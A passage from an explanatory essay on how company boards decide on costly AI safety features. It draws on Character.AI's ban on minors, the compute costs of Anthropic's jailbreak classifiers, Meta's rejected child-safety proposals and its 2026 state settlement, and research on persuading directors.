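The loss of revenue may have been small in dollars. Sacra's *Character.AI* estimates that the company was earning $30 million a year in July 2025. If minors brought in a tenth of that, closing chat to them would cost about $3 million a year, and a single lawsuit could easily cost more. The tenth is only a guess, since teenagers may be less likely than adults to pay for a subscription but may also spend more time on the service. Character.AI is private, so it has not had to publish how its sales changed.

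Earlier safety features had also left the company with fewer under-18 users to lose when it decided to close chat to minors. It had already added filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and a tool that gives parents some insight into their child's use. Anand said these changes had driven away much of its under-18 user base, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. The number of users a company loses to a new feature therefore depends on the features it has already added. Two features that would each drive away 5% of users if introduced alone may together drive away less than 10%.

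Anand denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing and cited research on how chatbots affect people over time. But in its announcement, the company mentioned questions from regulators. The company had both commercial and ethical reasons for the ban, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

### How fast running costs can fall

The best public figures on filters that block dangerous requests come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that learn what to block from examples based on a written list of rules. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

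A year later, Anthropic described a new version that added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. Every conversation first gets a check that uses very little computing, and only suspicious ones go on to a classifier that uses more.

For a company that spends $200 million a year on running its models, the first version of the filter would have cost about $47 million a year and the second about $2 million. If users send 100 million messages a day, the first version would have refused about 380,000 more of them, and the second would refuse about 50,000. These figures are based on Anthropic's measurements of its own traffic, and a company with more chemists among its customers might refuse more legitimate requests. A board that rejected a filter in 2025 because of its price would still have had good reason to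 reconsider in 2026.

Age checks can work in stages too. Character.AI first estimates a user's age with software that considers factors such as which characters the person chats with, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It asks for a face scan or an identity document only if that fails. Most adults never have to prove their age, so fewer should leave in annoyance.

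### Whether customers pay for safety

The invented company expects to keep $5 million in contracts because of its feature. Published research is little help in checking such a figure, because the closest studies measure what people will pay for something other than safety. In 2022, König, Wurster and Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. Participants hardly cared about energy use, and although they valued an assistant that could explain itself, a small increase in price cancelled that out.

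People who choose between imaginary products aren't spending their own money, so they may exaggerate what they would pay. Also, a user can read and enjoy an explanation at once, while almost no one who benefits from a filter that prevents a disaster will notice it.

Users' actual behaviour gives the commercial case mixed support at best. Teenagers left Character.AI when it added protections, and BFA Law notes that Roblox's app store ratings fell after it introduced age checks. But many of the users who object to these features are children, and often their parents are the ones paying. Schools and banks have other reasons to care about safety, because their own lawyers will ask what happens if the chatbot says something harmful.

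A company can get better evidence from its own customers than from general surveys. The sales staff can list the contracts they lost because a buyer wanted a control the product lacked. The company could also offer randomly chosen groups of parents a family plan with parental controls at different prices and see how many buy it. Until it has such evidence, directors should check whether the feature still makes sense without the $5 million. Without that money, the yearly loss in the example would grow to $12 million.

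### When losses are rare and huge

The largest benefit in the example, $18 million a year in avoided liability, is an average. In most years the company will owe nothing, but in a bad year it will owe $1.2 billion, more than it earns in a year.

A longer period makes the risk easier to picture. Over ten years, a 4% yearly chance means a 34% chance of at least one such loss. The feature lowers that to 22%. Directors may react differently to "one chance in three within ten years" than to "$48 million a year on average", although both describe the same risk.

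The average loss also doesn't show whether the company could survive a large one. If it had $500 million in cash, a $1.2 billion bill might force it to sell shares at a very low price, as Blue Bell did after its listeria outbreak, or to close down and lose all its future profits. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though insurers charge more than the average loss. On that reasoning, a board could sensibly pay $7 million a year for a feature that makes ruin less likely.

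Large funds, which can tolerate the failure of one company among hundreds, may prefer directors to base decisions on the average outcome. Directors and employees have much more to lose if their company fails, so they may be more cautious than the funds would like.

The average can depend on an event that nobody has seen. Suppose the $1.2 billion combines two outcomes: a loss of $500 million nine times out of ten, and a loss of $7.5 billion the tenth time. If the larger loss were $15 billion, the average would rise to $1.95 billion and the feature would be worth about $4 million more a year. The result would depend on the size of a loss that has a 0.4% chance of happening each year. Directors cannot determine that size from the company's own records, so they should ask to see the worst plausible case separately, with the reasoning behind it, before anyone includes it in an average.

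The commercial case for preventing the most extreme harms is systematically too weak, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company is worth $5 billion, its shareholders can lose at most $5 billion, whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $200 billion. A filter against biological weapons could therefore look like a poor investment because the disaster it prevents would cause far more damage than the company is worth.

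### Three views of the ethical case

Suppose the invented feature also prevents 30 serious injuries a year, such as self-harm that puts a teenager in hospital. The company loses $7 million a year, so it pays about $233,000 for each injury prevented. Directors can then discuss the ethical case without first agreeing on what an injury is worth, because they only have to decide whether $233,000 is too much. This figure depends heavily on the risk assessment. If the feature prevents only ten injuries a year, the company pays $700,000 for each injury prevented.

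Some directors would put a dollar value on the injuries and include it in the calculation. Governments do this when they decide whether a road needs a crash barrier. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for a life saved in 2023 and about a tenth of that for a serious injury. At about $1.4 million each, preventing 30 injuries adds $42 million, which turns the $7 million loss into a gain of $35 million. This counts some of the harm twice, because part of the avoided liability is compensation for the same injuries. But even without the avoided liability, the feature produces a gain of about $17 million.

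The best objection to this approach is that it lets a company injure some people so that others can profit. If the feature cost 10% of revenue instead of 2%, the company would reject it by the same calculation. Thirty young people a year would get hurt so that the company could keep $90 million, and they would not have agreed to this or shared in the money. A careful written calculation may also count against the company in court. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more harshly for having weighed the cost of safety against lives.

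Other directors would treat certain harms as limits that no profit justifies. A board could decide, for example, that its chatbot must not coach a child in self-harm, whatever the rule costs. Cost would then matter only in choosing how to comply. Such a rule is harder to weaken than a cost-benefit calculation, because nobody can get around it with a more optimistic revenue forecast.

No company can guarantee that its product will stay within a safety limit. A chatbot with two million teenage users will sometimes fail, and a limit of zero failures would force the company to close it. The board therefore has to accept some small chance of failure, and it can hardly choose between one in a million and one in ten million without considering what the difference costs. It can reduce this problem by limiting the company's conduct instead of the outcome. It could, for example, forbid management to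 keep a model on sale once tests show that it coaches children in self-harm, though someone would still have to decide how much testing is enough.

A third group would leave the question to regulators. Elected governments, unlike directors, have a public mandate to decide how much a child's safety is worth. A law also binds every company at once. Anand told TIME it would be "really sad for the industry" if Character.AI's young users simply moved to less careful platforms, and said that "this has to be regulated". If teenagers leave a careful company for a careless one, the careful company loses money and the teenagers may end up worse off.

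Laws often arrive after the harm, and a company usually knows about a problem before regulators do. When Character.AI closed its chats to minors, a nationwide ban was only a bill in the US Senate. If the company had waited for the bill to pass, its teenage users would have kept talking to the characters. Companies also lobby to shape the law, so a board that wants to leave the decision to regulators should at least give them its evidence and not pay lobbyists to oppose the rule.

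These views could lead to three different votes on the invented feature. Directors who use the government's price for the injuries would approve it. Those who believe in limits would approve it if the chatbot currently breaks one, and would care little about the $7 million. Those who defer to regulators would wait.

Under ordinary Delaware law, directors who vote for a safety feature still need a long-term business reason. They have a respectable one for the hypothetical feature, because the loss of $7 million a year is less than 1% of revenue and would disappear if the liability the feature avoids were somewhat larger. That argument would be much harder to make if the feature cost the company 11% of its revenue, as the cut to Roblox's forecast might suggest.

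## Safety features that Meta's leaders turned down, and what followed

Roblox and Character.AI went ahead with safety features that drove away users. Meta is the best-documented example of a company turning such features down, because US states that sued it obtained its internal messages and quoted them in court. The messages concern a ban on certain camera filters, parental controls for AI chatbots, and a request for more staff. The states' lawyers chose which passages to quote and wrote the account around them.

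### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

In November 2019, a vice president of product design at Meta emailed other executives a proposal to "disallow effects that mimic plastic surgery" on Facebook and Instagram. These effects reshape a user's face on camera, and mental health experts had told staff that the effects could harm users. Meta had already banned them temporarily, and the proposal would have made the ban permanent.

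According to filings in a Massachusetts lawsuit, reported by Silicon Republic, everyone who responded supported the ban on the filters until one executive said that Mark Zuckerberg questioned whether they "represent real harm". Staff arranged a meeting for 2 April 2020. The day before, it was cancelled, and Zuckerberg rejected the proposal by email and told staff to lift the temporary ban.

More than 30 states gave a similar account in a separate federal lawsuit. *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (Aarons and Mekelburg, 2023) reports that the states alleged Zuckerberg cancelled the meeting himself and dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic". The states also quoted a memo reminding Meta's leaders that academic researchers had linked Facebook and Instagram use to anxiety and body image problems, particularly among women and teenage girls.

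Zuckerberg's question about harm was fair. The passage from the memo describes a link between using the apps and feeling worse, which does not establish that the filters were the cause. But he decided without the meeting, which was the obvious place to hear what the experts had said. The objection about paternalism has some merit for adults, who can choose how to alter their own pictures. It is much weaker for a 14-year-old, and a ban limited to under-18s would have mostly avoided it.

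Meta replied in 2023 that every major social platform and smartphone camera has filters, and that it bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery. The states had complained about filters that imitate surgery without promoting it, so Meta's reply does not contradict them. They said young users could still find such filters on Instagram in October 2023, and alleged that Meta kept them because they served its interests. The reported quotations from Zuckerberg are about harm and paternalism, not revenue.

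### A request for more staff

In August 2021, Meta's well-being team asked for more people to work on bullying, harassment and "problematic use" (roughly, use that people struggle to control), areas it called "currently underinvested". Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, forwarded the team's email to Zuckerberg, recommended the investment and said the work was becoming "increasingly urgent".

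According to Silicon Republic, the Massachusetts filings claim that Zuckerberg ignored the request for months while other leaders kept supporting it. Clegg wrote again in November, and Susan Li, a senior finance executive, answered that staffing was too "constrained".

The emails are good evidence of what Clegg asked for and what Li replied, but weaker evidence that Zuckerberg ignored Clegg, since the two could have discussed the request in person. Meta was one of the most profitable companies in the world, so "constrained" presumably meant that it gave other projects priority for the available staff. Every department wants more people, and refusing some of them is a normal part of a finance executive's job, so a company can turn down safety work without anyone having to argue that the work is unnecessary.

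By the time Li replied, *The Wall Street Journal* had begun publishing reports based on Meta's internal research. The first appeared in September 2021, between Clegg's two emails. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the state investigation that led to the federal lawsuit followed those reports.

By late 2023, Meta had by its own count introduced more than 30 safety tools for teenagers and their families. Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, called the company's tools a "placebo", and some optional ones, such as Instagram's break reminder, got little use. In 2024 Meta launched Teen Accounts, which apply some protections automatically.

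### Parental controls for AI chatbots

The third refusal concerns an AI product, Meta's chatbots. In 2024, staff disagreed about whether parents should be able to turn them off for their children. One employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard" for such controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI team had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the exchange for a lawsuit against Meta, and Reuters reported it in January 2026. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that Zuckerberg did not want the chatbots to have "explicit" conversations with minors. He seems to have accepted limits on what the chatbots could say to minors, but refused to let parents turn them off.

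This message is weaker evidence than the emails about the filters. An unnamed employee was repeating what others had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and gave no reason for the decision. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". That is plausible, but Meta did not say what the missing documents would show.

In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots could have sexual conversations with minors, though a spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for them. Meta changed course in October 2025 and announced that it was building controls for parents. In January 2026, it stopped all teenagers from using its AI characters until those controls were ready. This went further than parents had asked. If Meta had let parents turn the characters off in 2024, it might have been able to keep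 them available to families who were happy with them.

### The August 2026 settlement

The federal case over Facebook and Instagram went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, without admitting wrongdoing.

Florida, New Mexico and Texas were left out. Texas made its own agreement for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Orlando Weekly reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" and promised to go to trial.

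The main settlement is usually put at up to $17.1 billion, paid over ten years. PPC Land (2026) added up the payments listed in the agreement and got a maximum of $17.2 billion, of which about $12.2 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar limits on teenagers' use, and if those with annual profits above $10 billion also pay the states a comparable amount. Some of the limits on Meta also depend on what its rivals do.

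| Term | At first | If rivals accept similar limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app, and two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payment | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion, if the most profitable rivals also pay |

Only a parent can loosen the daily limit, which does not count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes.

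Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though this could cost Meta another $5 billion. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Calvert points out in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that the same changes at rivals would also reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage. Both explanations are probably true.

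The agreement also requires Meta to mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers and offer them a feed in chronological order. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

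The agreement limits how often age checks may mistake teenagers for adults, and a board could have set such limits itself. If Meta uses another company's software, the software may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. For software that Meta builds, the limits are 7% and 14% in the first year.

The ban covers filters that change the faces of users under 18 in ways only cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup could achieve. It doesn't cover ordinary makeup effects or filters that turn someone into an animal or a fictional character. Meta said that disabling the banned filters made sense whether or not other platforms did the same, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then, more than six years had passed since Zuckerberg rejected the broader ban.

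Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it, and it took effect on 27 August. It is a consent judgment, so she can enforce it as a court order. Meta had to make its first payment by 26 September. It has until late December to add pauses during long sessions, until about the end of February 2027 for most other product changes, and until August 2027 for the new age checks.

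The judgment ends these states' consumer protection and child privacy claims over the conduct they alleged, but not the lawsuits by families and school districts. Meta lost two prominent cases over harm to young users in the spring of 2026, and thousands more were pending against it and its rivals in August, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

### Whether the refusals cost Meta money

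If Meta had banned the filters in 2020, almost all of the case it settled for $17 billion would have remained, because the states accused it of much more than keeping them. Calvert lists three groups of claims: that Meta misled the public about risks, that it used features that encouraged compulsive use, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. About $459 million of the settlement resolves separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data with outside companies. The states sued in October 2023, before the dispute over chatbots.

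The veto may still have added more to the settlement than the filters' share of the harm would explain, though nobody outside the negotiations can say how much. To argue that Meta deceived the public, the states needed to show what its leaders knew, and a written warning from executives followed by the chief executive's refusal is very useful evidence of that.

Directors would also have to count what Meta earned in the meantime. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, and even the maximum payment is less than 1% of that per year. The guaranteed part equals about 19 days of advertising revenue at Meta's rate in the second quarter of 2026.

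Meta has not published what the filters were worth to it, and the public evidence is consistent with the company having either made or lost money by refusing to ban them. If the filters added 0.1% to revenue by making Instagram more popular, they brought in about $200 million in 2025 alone. In that case, if a ban would have reduced the settlement by 1%, or about $170 million over ten years, Meta made money by refusing it. If the filters added nothing to revenue and the veto increased the settlement by a tenth, refusing the ban cost Meta more than $1.5 billion.

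The other practices probably mattered more to revenue, because a two-hour limit directly reduces the time Meta has to show ads. If all the disputed practices together added 2% to revenue, they would have brought in about $4 billion in 2025. At that rate, the revenue from them would match the maximum settlement in a little over four years, but the profit would take longer.

A board that looked only at Meta's settlement would underestimate the risk the company took, because the settlement was one of the better possible outcomes. The four states whose claims were on trial wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, about as much as the company's revenue for a year. Meta also had other legal costs, including a $2.4 billion charge in the second quarter of 2026.

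Someone proposing a safety feature can therefore cite the settlement as evidence that years of disputed decisions about children can cost a very large company more than $10 billion. However, a finance director is likely to notice that the settlement doesn't show how much a company will pay for refusing a single feature.

### What the board knew and could do

According to the documents, executives made these decisions. Zuckerberg vetoed the ban on filters, Li turned down the request for staff, and the leaders of the AI team cited Zuckerberg when they resisted parental controls. Zuckerberg also chairs the board, so at least one director knew about the filters. Press accounts of the filings name no other director.

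The other directors may still have known about the refusals. The states were suing the company and did not have to prove what its directors had heard, so their lawyers had little reason to quote board papers. The shareholders' case against Meta's directors could have produced testimony about how the board handled warnings, but it was about privacy and ended after one day of evidence. Two executives signed the 2026 settlement for Meta. A board would normally approve a payment of that size, but the refusals were years old by then, so approval would not show what the directors knew at the time.

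Zuckerberg's control of the shareholder vote would have made it difficult for the other directors to overrule him if they had wanted to. Meta's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns most of them. His position is similar to that of a founder who owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, where those 14 carry ten votes each and the rest carry one. The founder would have 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, with 14% of the stock.

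Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. The other directors could still outvote him to ban the filters or even dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with people who would reverse the decision. OpenAI's directors had to take Sam Altman back in 2023 because employees and investors sided with him, whereas Zuckerberg could overturn his dismissal without anyone else's support.

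Outside shareholders have even less influence. In the simplified company, a child safety proposal would fail with 38% of the vote even if all of them supported it. Meta's directors can still demand information, have their objections recorded in the minutes, or resign and explain why. Their legal duties still apply, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying Zuckerberg would have won anyway.

### What shareholders are entitled to hear

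Shareholders may never find out that a company rejected a safety feature. Before Meta's 2024 annual meeting, shareholder Matt Eisner sued the company and Zuckerberg, claiming that they had misled investors about Meta's ability to keep children safe. He asked the court to block the meeting until Meta corrected its proxy statement, the document that a company sends to shareholders before they vote.

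Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to block the meeting in June 2024 and dismissed the case that October. He found that Eisner had failed to show that shareholders lost money because of the alleged omissions, Stempel reports in *Meta Platforms defeats shareholder lawsuit over child safety claims*. Breyer also ruled that federal securities law did not require Meta to describe every child protection measure it had decided not to adopt. He wrote that Eisner would have had the company "tout the benefits of tools it ultimately rejected".

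This rule is practical because a large company rejects many ideas each year, most of them for good reasons, and investors would learn little from a full list. But it also means that important refusals tend to become public only when someone sues and obtains the company's emails, as the states did.

Breyer's decision does not allow a company to make misleading claims about the protections it has. The states' case against Meta was based partly on consumer protection law, and the 2026 settlement forbids the company from making misleading statements about its safety features.

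The ruling also concerns only what Meta must tell its shareholders. Directors have a much broader right to information and can ask management for the list of rejected features, even though shareholders cannot get it.

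## Winning the support of hesitant directors

At Meta, staff who wanted a safety feature ultimately had to persuade one person. At most companies a proposal needs a majority of the board, and directors can hesitate for different reasons. A better revenue forecast won't persuade a director who doubts that the chatbot harms anyone, while a director who worries about revenue may already accept that the harm is real. Whoever proposes the feature should find out what each director doubts before preparing an answer.

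### Why directors hesitate, and when they are right

Some directors doubt that the harm is real. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Many said product leaders treated their concerns as hypothetical, and one thought preventing harm would stay a low priority "until executives truly see the damage". A reasonable director should need less evidence than that. If two reviewers separately read the same sample of conversations and both find the chatbot encouraging self-harm, the director knows that it happens and can ask how often. It makes sense to refuse a safety feature if the evidence is only a few upsetting stories, or a study that links chatbot use to unhappiness without showing which causes which, and the company could learn more within weeks, though refusing is harder to justify if someone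 could die in that time. If a director insists on seeing past victims before acting on a danger such as biological weapons, the evidence would come too late.

Other directors accept that the harm is real but doubt that the feature would prevent it. Laboratory tests shouldn't reassure them much, because even if parental controls work in the laboratory, few families may switch them on. Comparing families who have the controls with similar families who don't would give much better evidence. A director is right to refuse a feature that would mostly give parents false confidence, or one that the company has built in a hurry. One of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described how a list of blocked terms, rushed out before public demonstrations, broke other systems at the same company. But a director who thinks a feature is too weak should also ask for a stronger one instead of settling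 for no protection.

Proposers usually prepare for the objection that a feature costs too much. A director who raises it should be willing to support the feature if it would pay for itself even on figures that the finance staff consider pessimistic, or if the board has previously accepted the same cost per injury prevented. Some feared drawbacks turn out to be small. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a safety worker it calls Dave, who often met engineers worried that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but did not find that this happened in practice. Roblox's costs, however, were larger than anyone expected. A director is right to refuse if a cheaper feature would prevent nearly as much harm, or if the company might not survive the expense.

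Whether a director is right to fear losing ground to rivals depends on where unhappy users would go. The company may be able to find out from people who left after an earlier restriction. If most of them stopped using chatbots, or if a law will soon bind every competitor, the fear should carry little weight. If teenagers would move to a chatbot with no protection, the objection is serious, and a less intrusive version of the feature might do more good than the original proposal. The board could also adopt the mild version now and promise the strict one once rivals have to do the same, which is roughly how Meta's settlement handles time limits.

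A director may like a safety feature but worry about the precedent that approving it would set. If the board accepts a loss of $7 million a year for parental controls, the safety team might return next quarter with a feature that costs $70 million and cite the earlier vote. The board can prevent this by recording its reasons. The minutes might say that it approved the controls because the harm was severe, the users were children and the cost was under 1% of revenue. A proposal without those qualities would then need its own justification. The director is right to refuse a proposal whose reasoning has no limit, such as a commitment to remove anything that could upset a teenager. But refusals also set precedents, and staff who have seen a good proposal fail may not bring the next one.

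The remaining fear, which directors seldom admit, is of creating a damaging record. A paper that estimates 200 bad conversations a year could become an exhibit in a lawsuit, and some directors would rather not receive it. But the employees who noticed the problem have probably written about it already. If the board refuses the paper, those messages will still exist, and the board will lose evidence that it took them seriously. Staying silent is also legally risky under Delaware's oversight duty, so the company's own lawyers are often the best people to answer this objection. A director can properly send back a paper that presents guesses as facts, or ask for legal advice in a separate document, but neither request is a reason to vote against the feature.

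### What researchers know about persuading leaders

Researchers have rarely observed a board making this kind of decision. Most of the relevant research concerns employees who tried to persuade their own managers or a product team in the same company.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of responsible AI work in companies. It reviews 161 studies that researchers conducted with people who develop AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development, and many describe leaders pushing back when it would cost money or delay a launch. The staff in these studies had four main ways of winning support: making the work easier to do, stressing long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and citing current or future regulation.

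Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two included a controlled experiment. The review is therefore a better guide to what employees believe has worked than to what changed a leader's mind. For example, an employee who won an argument about privacy may credit a slide when the chief executive was in fact responding to a regulator.

Ali and colleagues studied how employees with little formal power bring about change. They call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because these employees have to build support for a new practice person by person instead of ordering anyone to adopt it. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Many who declined an interview cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers,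 so the sample may lean towards people who had already left their companies or had little to lose.

Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly, but they struggled because launch dates took priority, ethics was hard to quantify, and reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships they depended on. One intern, whom the researchers call James, had three bosses in three months. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature of its platform alone than by limiting it, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

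That standard of proof was one-sided, because nobody seems to have asked the product teams for equally firm evidence that the restraint would hurt sales. A board can correct this by asking both sides how they know and how wrong they could be. In the invented chatbot company, the finance staff's forecast of a 2% revenue loss is as much a guess as the safety team's forecast of injuries prevented.

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed between February and July 2023 had the most success with legal arguments. One said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Interviewees also won support by presenting safety as part of product quality, or by acting during a public crisis, when product teams gave them unusual freedom.

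These arguments worked only for some problems. A product manager said that if a fairness problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it fixed. Another interviewee's team moved from making AI systems understandable to meeting legal requirements, and felt it now served the company and its regulators more than the product's users. Staff also had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't threaten launch dates. A director who hears that a safety team has "worked with" a product should therefore ask whether the product changed.

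An older study found even greater dependence on outside pressure. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Most of the interviewees' organisations acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them, and 11 of the 26 interviewees did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Deng and colleagues find that formal roles and reviews have become more common since then, so a proposer today is more likely to have an official process to use.

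Management researchers have long studied how employees get senior leaders to pay attention to a problem, which they call "issue selling". According to the abstract of *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), middle managers in two studies judged whether it was a good time to raise an issue mainly by whether top management was willing to listen and whether the company's culture was supportive. Dutton, Ashford and two other colleagues later asked 42 managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe successful and failed attempts. *Issue Selling in the Organization*, a summary of the results in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the managers presented issues in terms of the hospital's goals, involved the right people early, and paid attention to timing and formal channels. To do this well, they had to know who would object, what kind of data their leaders trusted, and which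 problems those leaders were already trying to solve.

The study relied on the memories of managers at a single hospital. Its advice plausibly applies to boards too, but directors, unlike a hospital's executives, spend only a few days a year on the company. A proposer therefore has much less chance to learn their habits or to try again a week later.

### Money, morals and the company's mission

Many of the employees in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed used long-term benefit as one of their main arguments, telling leaders that responsible AI would keep customers' trust, protect the brand and avoid legal trouble later. This argument suits directors well, since ordinary Delaware law already gives them a reason to think about the company's long-term value.

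Employees in many of the review's studies also said that arguments based on profit alone tended to produce surface-level compliance instead of real change. That could happen with parental controls. If the board approves them only to reassure parents and regulators, the cheapest version that does so is good enough. The company could announce the controls, put them four menus deep and collect most of the commercial benefit while protecting hardly any teenagers. Directors who have also accepted the ethical case have a reason to ask how many families use the controls.

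*The money or the morals* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) compared moral language with financial language in three surveys and an experiment. The business school Michigan Ross describes two of the surveys in *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*. In one, 141 working adults described times when they had raised a social issue with management. The other covered 88 employee-manager pairs. The employees reported what kind of argument they had used, and the managers rated how persuasive it was and reported whether the organisation had responded.

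In both surveys, employees were most persuasive when they tied moral language to the organisation's own mission and values. Moral language alone was less effective, as was financial language. Mayer suspects that a purely moral appeal can backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main business. The managers seem to have responded more because they expected to feel guilty if they did nothing than because the appeal inspired them to do good.

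In the experiment, however, the financial argument persuaded participants more than the moral one did. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they supervised staff at a manufacturing company and that an employee had suggested a green technology. Mayer suggests that the participants may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That could be right, but the surveys could also mislead, because employees choose what to say and may speak about morals mainly to bosses who already agree with them. The experiment avoided this problem because the researchers controlled the wording, although its participants had no real budget to protect.

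The research suggests adding a moral case in words the company has already used about itself, but gives no good reason to drop the financial case. A proposer at OpenAI could fairly ask how a chatbot that coaches a child in self-harm fits with the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity. A company that markets itself to families as a trustworthy homework helper has made a promise that parental controls would help it keep. If a company's mission statement is only about growth, the proposer may have to rely more on the financial case.

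A supervisor may approve a small budget out of guilt, but a director who votes for a costly feature may have to explain to shareholders how it serves the company. The proposer should give directors that explanation along with the appeal to conscience.

### Before and during the board meeting

Private conversations are a good way to find out what directors doubt. Sandlin and colleagues describe many directors as belonging to a "quiet middle", between those who have little interest in AI and those who know it well. Such a director may not want to ask how age estimation works in front of the rest of the board. Asking each director what evidence would change their mind also gives the proposer time to collect it. An employee usually can't contact a director directly, so the head of safety or the committee's chair may have to arrange these talks.

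Dave used a similar method with product teams. Before presenting results, he worked out with the team's manager and an engineer who had the most influence, and made sure that person would attend. On a board, the most influential person might be a former finance chief whose opinion on costs the others tend to follow.

A sponsor is someone with a vote who will argue for the feature when the people who proposed it are not in the room. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that no vice president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues found that leaders' backing brought ethics teams money, staff and help in negotiations. This support disappears when the sponsor leaves, so having two is safer.

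A sponsor on the board can also protect the people who raised the problem, because a director has much less to fear from an annoyed executive than a safety engineer does. Sam, as Ali and colleagues call one interviewee, said that arguing loudly for "putting more brakes on it" was risky because no official process allowed for it. Another interviewee, Dave, left his company because he expected to spot a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he spoke up.

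Independent experts help most when directors suspect that the safety team is exaggerating a problem or that management is playing it down. For example, a child psychiatrist could read 50 of the disputed conversations and tell the board which ones worried her. The board should choose the expert itself, or at least know who did. If the person proposing the feature has picked someone famous for opposing chatbots, the board should also hear from a second expert.

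Scenario exercises give directors some practice in handling a crisis. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company where independent experts trained directors by simulating a lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system. The directors had to decide how to respond, and the exercise exposed gaps in the company's processes. An insurer's board heard lawyers go through real claims involving AI. Another board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, from its own company, a competitor and a neighbouring industry. Sandlin and colleagues present all of these as successes, but they do not report measuring whether the directors made better decisions afterwards.

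For the chatbot, an exercise might begin with a journalist's call on a Friday evening about a teenager in hospital. The directors get the company's actual records and an hour to establish what the company knew and did. If they can't, the exercise has exposed a weakness in their reporting system, which is useful to know whether or not they approve the feature. A demonstration can be simpler. For example, a director could try to set up a rival's parental controls on a phone to judge whether ordinary parents could manage it.

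Evidence of customer demand differs from a promise of long-term benefit because it points to revenue the company could earn soon. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explainable AI gained support once customers showed they wanted it. A list of six school districts that turned the chatbot down because it lacked age controls would probably impress a finance director more than a paragraph about trust. Customer demand is of little use in arguing for a filter against biological weapons, since most of the people the filter protects are not customers.

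Employees can also point to outside pressure. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, some asked questions in meetings such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. One sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to key colleagues. According to Deng and colleagues, regulation has the most influence in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments, so it may be less useful at a young AI company that has neither.

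Timing matters with all of these methods. Several people told Ali and colleagues that their advice was more welcome early in a product's design than just before its launch. A crisis can also create an opportunity. One engineer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had built a way to separate types of sensitive content during tense periods such as elections, and this led to a broader project. A safety team that has already tested a proposal when a crisis comes can offer it to the board instead of a rushed fix.

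### Where honest persuasion ends

Every method described so far can mislead directors. A proposer can check for this by asking whether a director who later learned everything the proposer knew would feel deceived.

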